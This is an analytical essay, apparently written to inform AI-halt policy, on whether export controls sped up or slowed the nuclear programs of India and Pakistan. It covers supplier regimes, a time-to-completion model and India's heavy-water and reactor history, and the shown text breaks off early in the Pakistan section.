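# Did technology denial accelerate the nuclear programs of India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, and what does the record imply for an AI halt?

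## What was denied, and what would count as acceleration?

Technology denial means refusing a state the materials, equipment, fuel or know-how it needs for a program. Nuclear denial became organised policy after May 1974, when India exploded a device made with the help of imported technology. The main exporting countries then began to coordinate what they would sell, to whom, and on what terms. India and Pakistan were early targets, and Iran and North Korea came under United Nations sanctions from 2006. All four states still built large nuclear programs, and all but Iran built weapons.

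According to a popular reading of this history, denial backfired. Once cut off from suppliers, these states learned to make everything themselves, grew more stubborn, and got further, sooner, than they would have if the world had kept selling to them. The hardest part to establish is that they got there sooner, because showing this requires comparing what happened with a history in which suppliers never refused.

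An AI halt would be an international agreement to stop developing AI beyond a set level of capability or training scale. One obvious way to enforce it against an unwilling state is to deny that state advanced computer chips. People planning a halt ask about the nuclear record because, if denial makes a determined government finish sooner, denying chips could speed up development of the systems the halt is meant to prevent.

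### Two routes to a bomb

In practice, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon is made from highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope bomb-makers need. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent. Anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, though Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, puts the practical minimum for a warhead at 80 percent, and "weapons-grade" usually means about 90 percent.

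Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a state must then separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a state could make a bomb with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or with 8 kilograms of plutonium. Some experts think that even a state with no experience could make one with less.

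Each route has a bottleneck. For uranium, it is the enrichment plant. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plant has to separate them by a mass difference of about one percent, usually by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in long chains of gas centrifuges. For plutonium, a state needs a reactor, fuel for it, in some designs heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), and a reprocessing plant that can handle intensely radioactive material. Writing in 2016, Acton counted nine states that ran both enrichment and reprocessing plants, five that only enriched and one that only reprocessed, compared with more than seventy that had significant nuclear activities. He estimated that enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost a newcomer at least a few hundred million dollars.

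Denial is possible only because of gaps like these. They are harder to maintain than the small number of owners suggests, because a supplier can refuse to ship a machine and still lose the drawings. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all run centrifuges descended from designs taken illicitly from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and Acton adds that India and Brazil may do so too.

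The other difficulty is that the same plants serve civilian power. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To make reactor fuel at 4 percent uranium-235, a plant must remove 825 of the uranium-238 atoms, leaving 168. Going on to 20 percent means removing another 140, and going from there to 90 percent means removing only about 27 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, so this is a rough guide. A country with an entirely legal stock of power-reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the separation needed to reach 90 percent.

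Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It shrinks as the state adds centrifuges, improves them, or builds up a stock of partly enriched uranium. It does not include the time needed to turn the weapons-grade uranium into a working weapon.

The IAEA uses safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use, mainly by keeping account of it. Outside a reactor the amount of each isotope does not change, so inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out. Measurements are inexact and inspectors can only sample, so they get statistical confidence rather than proof. Safeguards also do not physically stop anyone from diverting material. Acton writes that specialists often compare them to burglar alarms rather than door locks. Some agreements cover only a particular imported reactor or batch of fuel. Comprehensive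 or "full-scope" safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country, and exporters' main dispute from 1975 until 1992 was whether to require buyers to accept them.

### The controls, from 1970 to 2006

The United States refused to share any nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, it then began selling reactors and fuel on condition that they be used peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, wrote a similar bargain into international law. Every member except the five recognised nuclear powers had to forgo weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in return could expect "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Exports of nuclear material, and of equipment specially designed to process it, had to be placed under safeguards. These rules regulated nuclear trade more than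 they denied it. Iran and North Korea joined the treaty, though North Korea later withdrew. India and Pakistan never joined.

The treaty did not define "specially designed" equipment, so between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The Zangger Committee's *History* gives the three conditions they agreed on for exports. The buyer must not divert the material to explosives, the IAEA must safeguard it, and nobody may re-export it to a country that refuses the same terms. Exporting anything on the list "triggers" safeguards, hence the name "trigger list". The IAEA circulated the list in September 1974, a few months after India's test, but the members had agreed on its substance in 1972.

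Washington worried that the list covered hardware and materials but not know-how, and that France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the treaty nor the committee and could undercut the other suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, brought France into a small, secret club with Canada, Japan, West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Dean Rust, then an American arms-control official, said in an oral history published by ADST, which collects the recollections of US diplomats, that the group's purpose was to set common rules so that buyers couldn't play one seller off against another.

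The group agreed its guidelines in 1975, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. Suppliers would ask the buyer's government for an assurance that it would not use the goods for nuclear explosions. They would also require guards and fences around the material, control resale, and insist that an exported enrichment plant keep its uranium below 20 percent enrichment unless the supplier agreed otherwise. They promised only "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology itself. They could not agree to require full-scope safeguards because France opposed them, so a supplier could still sell a safeguarded reactor to a country that also ran an uninspected plant. George Vest, the State Department official who helped found the group, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development of a weapons capability.

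According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), an account based on British archives, the group's full membership did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991, mainly because the dispute with France could not be resolved and the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing. During those years there was no shared list of dual-use goods, meaning ordinary industrial items that can also be used in a nuclear plant. Inverters, for example, control the frequency of an electricity supply. They are used to drive elevators, but some can also drive centrifuges. When British officials noticed Pakistan shopping for inverters, they had to approach other manufacturing countries one at a time.

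American law went further than the group did. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) describe the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. A country without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards before it can have a cooperation agreement with the United States, and must get American consent before reprocessing American fuel. It loses its supplies if it tests a device, breaks its safeguards agreement or carries on with weapons work. The president can waive the export conditions when refusal would seriously harm nonproliferation or security. The Act also required the United States to reopen existing agreements with friendly states such as Japan and Australia, and Rust recalled writing assessments of the new ones for years. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified*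 that the Act's short-term effect on building an international framework had been limited.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that a secret Iraqi weapons program had bought centrifuge components from Western companies. As the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains, Iraq had acquired unlisted goods and used them to build listed ones. The group responded in 1992 by adopting a second list, with 67 categories of dual-use items according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. France joined the NPT that year, so full-scope safeguards finally became a condition for new exports of reactors, fuel and other trigger-list goods to states other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Members also began to tell each other about licences they had refused. In 2004 they added a catch-all rule for unlisted goods headed to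 a weapons program, and in 2008 they made an exception to the safeguards condition for India's civilian plants.

Exporters coordinated all of this voluntarily until the UN Security Council stepped in. A 2004 resolution required every state to have export controls. On 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council banned the supply of nuclear technology to that country, and in December it imposed a similar ban on Iran. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reproduces the text of the Iran resolution, which made the NSG's lists legally binding.

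Any verdict depends on the dates, because denial changed over time and differed among the four countries. In 1980, a buyer faced a trigger list, a strict American law, and very patchy control of the industrial goods that a centrifuge program needs. Controls were considerably tighter by 1995, and Acton thinks it almost certain that the tighter rules helped to slow the clandestine programs discovered since. The UN measures of October 2006 could not have hastened or delayed the North Korean test that preceded them.

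### Denial is not the same thing as punishment

Export controls, trade embargoes, computer worms and air strikes affect a nuclear program in different ways, and evidence about one is of little use in judging another. Writers on this subject often group them all as "pressure" and ask whether pressure works.

Technology denial withholds an input a program needs, so it can slow the program without changing anyone's mind. Sanctions are penalties meant to change a government's conduct, whether or not they touch the technology. In the late 1970s, Congress cut off American economic and military aid to Pakistan while diplomats tried to shut down Pakistan's purchasing network. The aid cutoff was a sanction, and the work against the network was denial. Sabotage damages equipment in secret, for instance with malicious software or doctored parts. A military attack destroys it openly, as Israeli attacks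 did to reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

The UN resolutions combine the first two. The resolution on Iran states both purposes in a single sentence of its preamble, to "persuade Iran to comply" and to "constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies", and it both bans equipment and freezes bank accounts. The resolution on North Korea (UN Security Council, 2006) bans luxury goods in the same paragraph as nuclear and missile technology. The luxury goods ban is meant to put pressure on the leadership, not to keep the engineers from getting equipment, so its failure would not show whether the ban on nuclear equipment delayed them.

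The effects of these measures are hard to separate because governments tend to apply them to the same state in the same years. Carl Robichaud, who has run grant programs in nuclear security, argues in Asterisk that the measures also depend on one another, since controls worked partly because they were backed by the threat of sanctions and military force. But an air strike gives a government a new reason to want a deterrent by showing that the country is in physical danger, whereas a refused export licence is only an insult and an inconvenience. If a state redoubles its efforts after a bombing, that is therefore evidence about the effect of bombing, not of technology denial.

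### Speed, self-sufficiency and resolve

Denial can also affect a program in three separate ways, and people who argue that it backfires tend to prove one and then claim all three.

Denial accelerated a nuclear program if the state reached a given capability earlier than it would have without denial. The capability has to be specified because a first working enrichment plant, a first bomb's worth of material, a first test and a stock of fifty weapons can be many years apart, and denial may delay one of them much more than another.

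Indigenization is the replacement of foreign inputs with ones made at home. Denial very plausibly causes it, since a state that cannot buy an input must make it or go without. But a state can become more self-sufficient and still lose a lot of time, because learning to make an input probably takes longer than buying it. The skills it gains help later, when it expands the program or faces another embargo, so indigenization could delay the first bomb but speed up production of later ones.

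Resolve is how much hardship a government will accept to continue its program, so the target's own view matters a lot. Sood (2018), in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*, reports that in the 1970s and 1980s India saw the supplier groups as neo-colonial "technology denial regimes", and that part of its nuclear establishment came to treat autonomy as an article of faith and any talk of needing foreign technology as heresy. This is decent evidence that denial hardened attitudes. Such attitudes could also slow a program, because engineers who regard foreign help as heresy may turn down help that would have saved them time.

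All four states made steady progress under heavy controls, but that alone does not show that the controls accelerated their programs, which would probably have progressed without them too. Acton cites Scott Kemp's argument that nuclear-weapons technology has not advanced for half a century while the industrial skills of ordinary states have kept growing, so a country would find the weapons easier to build each decade with or without an embargo.

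Likewise, slow progress under denial does not prove that denial caused the delay, because some of the technology is hard to develop anyway. The United States worked on laser enrichment for 27 years, spent more than two billion dollars, faced no embargo, and still dropped the effort in 1999.

Looking only at these four countries also creates a selection effect. Supplier states reserve their toughest measures for governments that have already decided to defy them, so heavily sanctioned countries are largely the most determined ones. The sample leaves out governments that shelved their plans after weighing the likely consequences. Robichaud thinks sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, but that the prospect of sanctions has deterred others.

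### A test: work divided by effort

A simple model makes the acceleration claim precise. Let the time to reach a capability equal the work it requires divided by the effort a state puts in per year:

T = W / E

Work is everything the program has to do, from designing machines to building plants and fixing what breaks. Effort is the money, skilled people and political priority usefully applied to that work. Denial adds work because engineers must copy or invent what they would have bought, find a smuggler, or redesign around a missing part. It may also add effort, because an angry or frightened government spends more. If work rises by a fraction w and effort by a fraction e, the program takes (1 + w) / (1 + e) times as long, so it finishes sooner than it would have without denial only if e is larger than w.

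Take a program that would need ten years if suppliers kept selling, and suppose that denial raises its work by 60 percent. (The figure is invented for illustration.)

| Rise in effort | Years to finish | Compared with no denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 6 years late |
| 30 percent | 12.3 | 2.3 years late |
| 60 percent | 10 | On time |
| 100 percent | 8 | 2 years early |

In the second row, a government has raised its effort by almost a third in response to foreign pressure. Its officials would truthfully say that the nation had rallied, and a visitor would see new factories and larger budgets, but the government would still be more than two years behind.

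If the government takes two years to react, it will have completed two of the sixteen units of work and must do the other fourteen in eight years to finish on the original date, so its effort must rise by 75 percent instead of 60. Denial that comes late can neither delay nor accelerate the program as much. With four years of work left, a 60 percent increase in that work adds at most 2.4 years, and a government that doubled its effort at once would finish less than a year early.

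Effort is also harder to raise than a budget. If a country has two hundred people who understand centrifuges, doubling their funding will not give it four hundred next year, and the extra money may go to buildings that stand half empty. A program that is already a top national priority has little room to speed up. Denial would be most likely to accelerate a program that had a small budget and little government attention until the denial prompted the government to act.

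Only the effort that denial caused belongs in e. States build bombs mostly because they are worried about neighbours and enemies, and those worries often intensify just as an embargo begins. If a rival tests a weapon in May and suppliers cut off trade in June, either event could explain a budget that doubles in July. Minutes and budget papers from before and after the cutoff are much better evidence of the cause than speeches about self-reliance, which a government under embargo has every reason to give whatever its engineers are saying in private.

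Denial might reduce the work, which is the one real exception to the model. A government whose slow route is blocked may switch to a quicker one that it had overlooked or underrated. Scarcity can also raise the price of forbidden goods enough to attract new sellers, and buying from a well-stocked black market saves a lot of engineering. Either mechanism can speed up a program only if the government was already making a mistake, because a well-informed government that wanted the bomb quickly would have taken the faster route, or paid the higher price, without waiting for an embargo. Governments do make such mistakes, so the possibility needs checking case by case.

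## Did the cutoff after 1974 speed up or slow down India's program?

India had bought or built almost everything it needed for a nuclear explosion before any supplier tried to stop it. An article in Foreign Policy (1986) recounts that the plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran on American heavy water. The reactor, CIRUS, was a research reactor near Bombay that started up in 1960 with 19 tons of the water. India also had its own reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and a staff with almost twenty years of practice. Sood gives much of the credit to Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran the new Department of Atomic Energy. Bhabha's joint projects with other countries gave a small group of young scientists the confidence to later work alone. India started Asia's first research reactor in 1956 and its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, in 1969. Tarapur had two American-built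 reactors, and a Canadian-designed power reactor followed in Rajasthan in 1972.

On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran. They put its yield at 12 kilotons, similar to the Hiroshima bomb, though some estimates are as low as 8. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and talked of using such blasts to extract oil. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history based on archives in several countries, dates Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's decision to 1972. The controls came after the test, so they could only have affected what India built afterwards.

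India faced little financial penalty at first. In June 1974 its aid donors pledged $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before, because high oil prices had hurt India's economy. India in the 1970s is therefore an unusually clean case of technology denial, since suppliers withheld nuclear goods while donors kept sending money.

### What suppliers withheld, and what India used instead

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation at once. It had helped build the first Rajasthan reactor, and a twin was under construction. The two governments initialled a new agreement in March 1976 after a year of negotiation, but two months later Canada ended its help for good. Indian engineers finished the second reactor with what they had learned from the Canadians. It began supplying the grid in late 1980, eight years after its twin had started up, and the first of two similar reactors at Madras followed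 in 1983. Homi Sethna, who had headed the department, said years later that other countries' unwillingness to help "was what helped us."

Sarkar judges that the reactor program suffered. In March 1979 a Canadian delegation came to New Delhi, hoping that India's trouble finishing the reactors would persuade it to accept full-scope safeguards, but India again refused. So the Indian government chose to accept at least part of the delay to keep inspectors out of its other plants.

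The dispute over fuel for the Tarapur reactors made the United States an unreliable supplier but did not close the plant. The reactors need low-enriched uranium, which the United States had agreed to supply in 1963. A 1978 American law made further shipments conditional on full-scope safeguards, and India replied that Washington could not rewrite a contract fifteen years later. President Carter overrode the law in June 1980 to send two more shipments. In July 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel until the original agreement ran out in 1993. After that, China and then Russia sold India fuel for Tarapur.

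France was an odd choice for this role, because it had spent the previous eight years trying to get India to accept stricter terms. Before the test, the French atomic energy commission was one of India's least demanding partners. It was helping with an experimental breeder reactor at Kalpakkam (a breeder makes more fuel than it uses), and on 7 May 1974 it signed an agreement with India on safeguards for the reactor's French-supplied highly enriched uranium. India carried out its explosion eleven days later, and the head of the commission sent a telegram of congratulations. The French foreign ministry was horrified, especially after *The Economist* reported that August that French technology had been a key factor in the test. President Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington and tighter control of the commission, so he made the commission reopen its Indian contracts. France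 asked India to promise not to use French material in explosions and to accept new safeguards connected with the breeder. India refused both requests, and the talks were still deadlocked in early 1979.

Heavy water was much harder to replace. India's newer reactors needed it because they burn natural uranium, and they leaked it steadily. India had bought its first heavy water plant from Germany in 1962 and built others with French and Swiss help, but the plants had fires and breakdowns. According to the Foreign Policy article, they had a combined capacity of more than 300 tons a year but never made more than 50 tons in a year before 1984–85.

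The Soviet Union agreed in June 1976 to supply 200 tons, but it insisted on IAEA safeguards and a promise that India would not use the resulting plutonium in any explosive. India could accept those terms for the Rajasthan reactors, which inspectors already visited, but not for the two Madras reactors or Dhruva, a large home-built research reactor near Bombay, because it wanted to run all three without inspection.

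The Foreign Policy article calculated that by 1985 India was 293 tons short of uninspected heavy water, based on its known production and legal imports minus leakage. Each Madras reactor needed 250 tons to start, and Dhruva needed 78. India could have supplied the first Madras reactor in 1983 by draining the older Rajasthan reactor, which was shut for repairs. But even if India had drained that reactor again in 1985, only about 140 tons of its water was free of safeguards, so roughly 150 tons had no legal explanation. The article's suspected sources were a secret purchase from China or diversion from inspected stocks, and it ruled out the Soviet Union as too strict.

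It seems to have been right about India's shortage of heavy water but wrong about the Soviets. Milhollin (1988), in *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry*, traced a 1985 shipment of 6.8 tons of Soviet heavy water that a West German company put on flights bound for India. The Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* cites shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables as evidence that India received at least 80 tons of Soviet heavy water and 26.5 tons of Norwegian heavy water between 1983 and 1989, besides Chinese shipments. The German broker Alfred Hempel arranged these sales, which India has always denied. In Down To Earth's *Absurd charge*, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission answers that a country that makes and exports heavy water had no need of Norway's. That answer fits the 1990s, but India's own auditor calculated that its plants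 had made only about 190 tons from 1978 to 1986, when its four uninspected reactors needed 600.

By the mid-1990s India had a surplus of heavy water and sold 100 tons to South Korea. It had taken about twenty years to become self-sufficient. In the meantime, India relied partly on smuggled heavy water to run the reactors on which its bomb-making capacity depended.

The Dhruva reactor started up in August 1985 and, after standing idle for most of 1986, became India's largest source of weapons-grade plutonium. Before 1983 India had enough plutonium for five to ten bombs, but it had promised its suppliers to use all of it peacefully. Foreign Policy estimated that Dhruva and the Madras reactors could together produce enough for about 15 bombs a year, none of it covered by such promises.

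This is the one place where denial may have helped the weapons program. Foreign suppliers would have made inspections a condition of their help, and their departure left India with large reactors that no supplier could insist on inspecting. But it is hard to say how much difference their departure made. India could have put the Madras reactors under safeguards and bought heavy water for them openly, but it went to great trouble to avoid this, which suggests that it would have wanted some uninspected reactors even if Canada had never left.

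### Power: late, small and short of money

India had about 600 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 1979–80, and no more than 950 by 1987. The Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian think tank, attributes this to the loss of foreign technology after 1974, which delayed existing projects and pushed them over budget. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* also blames isolation for the poor performance of the finished reactors. Until the mid-1990s, their capacity factors (the share of their maximum possible output that they actually produced) were among the lowest in the world. Neither source separates the effect of denial from that of inexperience or bad management, but an eight-year gap between twin reactors is hard to explain without denial.

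The shortfall that people quote most often is weaker evidence that the export controls slowed India's program. In 1984 the Department of Atomic Energy set a target of 10,000 megawatts by 2000, but at the start of 2000 India had 2,280. The planners chose that target ten years after the cutoff, when they already knew about the controls. Ramachandran explains in *Thwarted nuclear ambitions* that they believed Indian research and industry could already do everything required.

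The program was short of money. According to Ramachandran, the plan needed 15,006 crore rupees up to 1997–98, and the government allocated 2,617 crore, a little over a sixth. (A crore is ten million.) The department cut the target to 5,700 megawatts in 1990 and to 3,720 in 1994. The minister responsible gave parliament the same explanation, recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Power Production* (1999). For the 1992–97 five-year plan, the department had proposed spending 15,125 crore. The government approved 4,261 crore, with only 761 crore to come from its own budget. A minister has reasons to blame "resource constraints" rather than accept the question's word, "sluggishness", but the budget figures support her explanation.

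Other domestic problems made things worse. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to longer safety reviews in India. The department also ordered equipment for ten reactors before it had the funds to start building them. Auditors later found more than 1,000 crore rupees' worth of this equipment unused, some of it deteriorating.

So denial gave India's power program extra work, and the government badly underfunded it instead of making a greater effort. But foreign suppliers often bring credit with them, so some of India's shortage of money may have resulted indirectly from having so few foreign sellers. When Russia later agreed to build two reactors at Kudankulam, for example, it offered a soft loan for 80 percent of the cost.

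Indian engineers did eventually acquire the skills. Average capacity factors rose from 60 percent in 1995 to 85 percent in 2001–02, while the embargo was still in force. In 2005 the engineers brought a new, larger reactor at Tarapur into operation seven months ahead of schedule, five years after pouring the first concrete. Defenders of the self-reliance story can fairly cite these results, but they came about a quarter of a century after Canada left.

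The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) found that a uranium shortage had cut the heavy water reactors' capacity factor from 80 percent in 2002–03 to 50 percent in 2007–08, with a loss of almost 22 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The auditors blamed the Department of Atomic Energy, not foreigners. India's estimated reserves were enough to run 10,000 megawatts of reactors for forty years, but the department had opened mines late, built too little milling capacity, and sought approval for four new reactors despite knowing that a shortage was coming. About 93,000 tons of ore were waiting at the mills in March 2007.

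Both explanations are partly true. Poor planning caused the uranium shortage, and the embargo prolonged it. A country that can import uranium can fix such a shortage by ordering more, but India had to open a mine, which takes ten to fifteen years from the start of exploration.

Events after the embargo ended are better evidence than any of the official explanations. From 2008 India could import uranium, but only for reactors under safeguards. A new reactor in Rajasthan, which India had opened to inspectors, started up in November 2009 on Russian fuel. Another of the same type, at Kaiga, was outside safeguards, and denial was still delaying it in 2010. It had to wait for Indian uranium and came into service about thirty months late.

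### Weapons: 24 years between tests

India did not test again until May 1998, when it exploded five devices. The archives do not support taking this 24-year gap as a sign that denial held up the weapons program.

For the first few years after 1974, India hardly had a weapons program to slow down. Joshi (2015), in *The Imagined Arsenal*, used the papers of Gandhi's closest advisers to study what the government thought the 1974 explosion had achieved. The finance ministry wanted to count it as a nuclear deterrent. The defence ministry disagreed, because nobody was turning the device into a weapon. Joshi also found no sign that India was developing a bomber or missile to carry one. Morarji Desai, who replaced Gandhi in 1977, said publicly that India would conduct no more nuclear explosions.

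India's test preparations in 1981 are the best evidence that it could have tested sooner. Gandhi was back in office, Pakistan was buying centrifuge equipment abroad, and Indian scientists wanted to try smaller devices and a better trigger. Workers began preparing the Pokhran site in February 1981 and were still digging shafts in the first half of 1982. Seven years of nuclear embargo had evidently not stopped India from preparing for a second test.

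Sarkar argues that Gandhi was also using the shafts as a bargaining chip. When India's foreign secretary, Maharajakrishna Rasgotra, visited Washington in May 1982 to discuss Tarapur, the American official Lawrence Eagleburger asked him, "what are you doing in Pokhran?" That month Gandhi told a reporter that a test was not likely, and in July she got the French fuel. Sarkar infers an informal bargain, similar to those Washington had already reached with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, in which India got fuel in return for not testing. She admits that the bargain is hard to trace in the primary sources, but it is a reasonable inference from the timing.

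If she is right, denial helped delay the second test, though it did not deprive Indian engineers of anything they needed for it. The United States had something India wanted for an ordinary power station and could trade it for restraint. This worked because India still depended on American reactors it had bought in the 1960s. Washington would have had less to offer a fully self-sufficient India.

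After 1982 the government built up its capabilities without testing. It launched a missile program in 1983 and started up the Dhruva reactor in 1985. It had already ordered aircraft that India could not yet make, forty Jaguars in 1978 and forty Mirage 2000s from France in 1982. Both types could carry nuclear weapons, and no export controls blocked the purchases. Sood adds that Indian rocket engineers worked closely with American, Soviet and French colleagues through the 1970s. The main exporters did not agree to restrict missile technology until 1987, after India had put its own satellite into orbit.

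Fear of punishment probably mattered more as time went on. Under American laws of 1976 and 1977, countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards could lose aid, and India still relied on foreign aid. In December 1995 American officials confronted the Indian government with satellite evidence of new activity at Pokhran, and no test followed. India tested in the spring of 1998 under the Bharatiya Janata Party, whose leaders had been calling for nuclear weapons since the early 1980s. The arrival of a government already committed to the bomb explains the timing better than any technical breakthrough does.

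Denial may still have slowed the weapons program. If India had found heavy water more easily, it might have started its uninspected reactors earlier and accumulated plutonium faster. But India already knew how to make most of what the weapons program needed, and the quantities were small. The controls did much more damage to the power stations, which were not their main target, because those required large quantities of goods that India did not know how to make.

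### Did denial make India self-reliant?

Indian insiders usually tell the story with more pride. Rajagopala Chidambaram helped carry out both rounds of tests and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission during the second. The Tribune's *1974 curbs pushed India to nuclear self-reliance* summarises the argument in his memoir, *India Rising*, that the restrictions forced India to make things for itself and so paved the way for the 1998 tests. Chidambaram also thinks the restrictions "would have been imposed on India in any case", because India had refused since 1968 to join the NPT.

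That second point is plausible, and it counts against the idea that India could have escaped the controls by not testing. But it doesn't show what India would have built if suppliers had kept selling. That depends on whether India was already trying to do without them, and to a large extent it was. It chose heavy water reactors in 1964 partly because they needed no enriched fuel and Indian industry could manufacture their parts. The program also officially aimed to produce all the basic materials of atomic energy at home. When Canada left, Indian engineers already had a reactor design they could copy and a plan to build more reactors.

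Sarkar finds that the program's leaders wanted "freedom of action", and that before 1974 they sought it by dealing with as many foreign partners as possible, so that no single country could control them. They bought from Canada, the United States, France and the Soviet Union, and played down how much they had bought. Gandhi told the public that the 1974 explosion involved no dependence on any other country, although a Canadian reactor had produced the plutonium. Denial made it much harder to draw on many foreign suppliers. Chidambaram is therefore right that the embargo pushed India towards making more at home, but it sped up a policy India already had, and smugglers and friendly governments supplied many of the things the embargo blocked.

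The Department of Atomic Energy has also told a quite different story, in which it blames the nonproliferation regime for its failure to live up to its potential. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pride people take in what denial made them do, because the reactor program seems to have become more self-reliant but also slower and smaller. It is much harder to show that India reached any particular capability earlier than it would have with open trade. To argue this about the 1998 tests, one would have to show that imports would have made Indian scientists less able to build a bomb, yet their main bomb-making assets before 1974 had all involved imports.

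Denial seems to have hardened India's attitude. In July 1977 Indian diplomats learned that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was considering inviting India to join. A senior official, M. A. Vellodi, advised the foreign minister that the group saw India "less as potential supplier than as potential customer" and wanted to tie it to the treaty's rules by another route. The government decided to decline any invitation. By the 1990s, Sarkar writes, nonproliferation had become a dirty word in Indian politics. This attitude made India resist full-scope safeguards for longer, which kept the embargo in place and the power program short of supplies.

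### The 2008 waiver and the program in 2026

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear plants under safeguards. India did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons. It separated its civilian plants from its military ones and agreed to open eight more power reactors to inspectors, beyond the six already covered or due to be.

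The waiver solved the fuel problem quite quickly. By 2017 the fourteen reactors under safeguards were running at their rated capacity on imported uranium, and Indian mines had to supply only the other eight and the military program. This also left more of India's own uranium available for weapons if the government wanted it.

It helped construction much less. In 2009 India's nuclear power company was aiming for 60,000 megawatts by 2032, most of it from large imported reactors. French and American companies signed preliminary agreements but then stalled, because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 strengthened local opposition to new plants. Only Russia has gone ahead, at Kudankulam, under an agreement from 1988. Reactors of India's own design have also been slow to build. Builders poured the first concrete for a new 700-megawatt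 reactor at Kakrapar in November 2010 and expected to finish in five years, but it did not supply the grid until January 2021. The causes included late deliveries from Indian manufacturers, worries about liability and a shortage of money.

India took ten years to build a reactor of a familiar type even after the embargo ended, which suggests that the embargo was not the main reason the program stayed small. The shortage of money and the liability law resulted from India's own decisions. Still, 34 years of isolation may have left its industry too weak to expand quickly, and a more open program might have had better suppliers by 2010.

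The government's magazine New India Samachar (2025) gives India's nuclear capacity as 8,780 megawatts from 25 reactors, up from about 4,780 in 2014. That is still less than the 10,000 megawatts India had planned for 2000. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *India's 100 GW target affirmed*, the reactors supply about 3 percent of the country's electricity, and eight more are under construction. A large prototype breeder reactor that India designed itself and expected to start in 2010 first sustained a chain reaction in April 2026. The government now wants 100,000 megawatts by 2047, and in December 2025 it replaced the nuclear liability law and opened the industry to private companies.

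The arsenal has grown more steadily. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports the Federation of American Scientists' estimate that India has produced around 190 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives the same number, which The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* compares with 170 for Pakistan and 620 for China. Nobody outside the program has counted the warheads, and Eastern Eye explains that the federation works from an estimated 730 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, give or take 170. Assuming four kilograms per warhead, it gets a range of 140 to 225. Much of that plutonium probably came from Dhruva, which is still producing plutonium outside safeguards.

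## Did denial push Pakistan to a faster route to the bomb?

India had made its plutonium before suppliers organised against it. In 1974 Pakistan had no means of making bomb material, so denial could affect much more of its program.

Pakistan approved money for a uranium centrifuge plant more than three years before American pressure ended the sale of a French reprocessing plant in 1978. This timing undercuts the usual argument that denial backfired. According to that argument, Pakistan planned to extract plutonium in the French plant and turned to centrifuges, which no inspector could visit, because it lost the sale. It then had enough material for a bomb by 1983. If that were right, Pakistan would be the exception to the model of work and effort, because denial would have pushed it onto a quicker route.

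### Bhutto's decision in 1972

In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, said that if India made an atomic bomb Pakistan would make one too, even if its people had to eat grass. Few Pakistani leaders agreed with him until December 1971, when Pakistan lost a war with India and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Bhutto took power that month. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, dates the weapons program to 24 January 1972, when he committed the country to a bomb at a secret meeting of scientists in Multan. India's first nuclear test was still two years away and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet exist, so neither can explain the decision.

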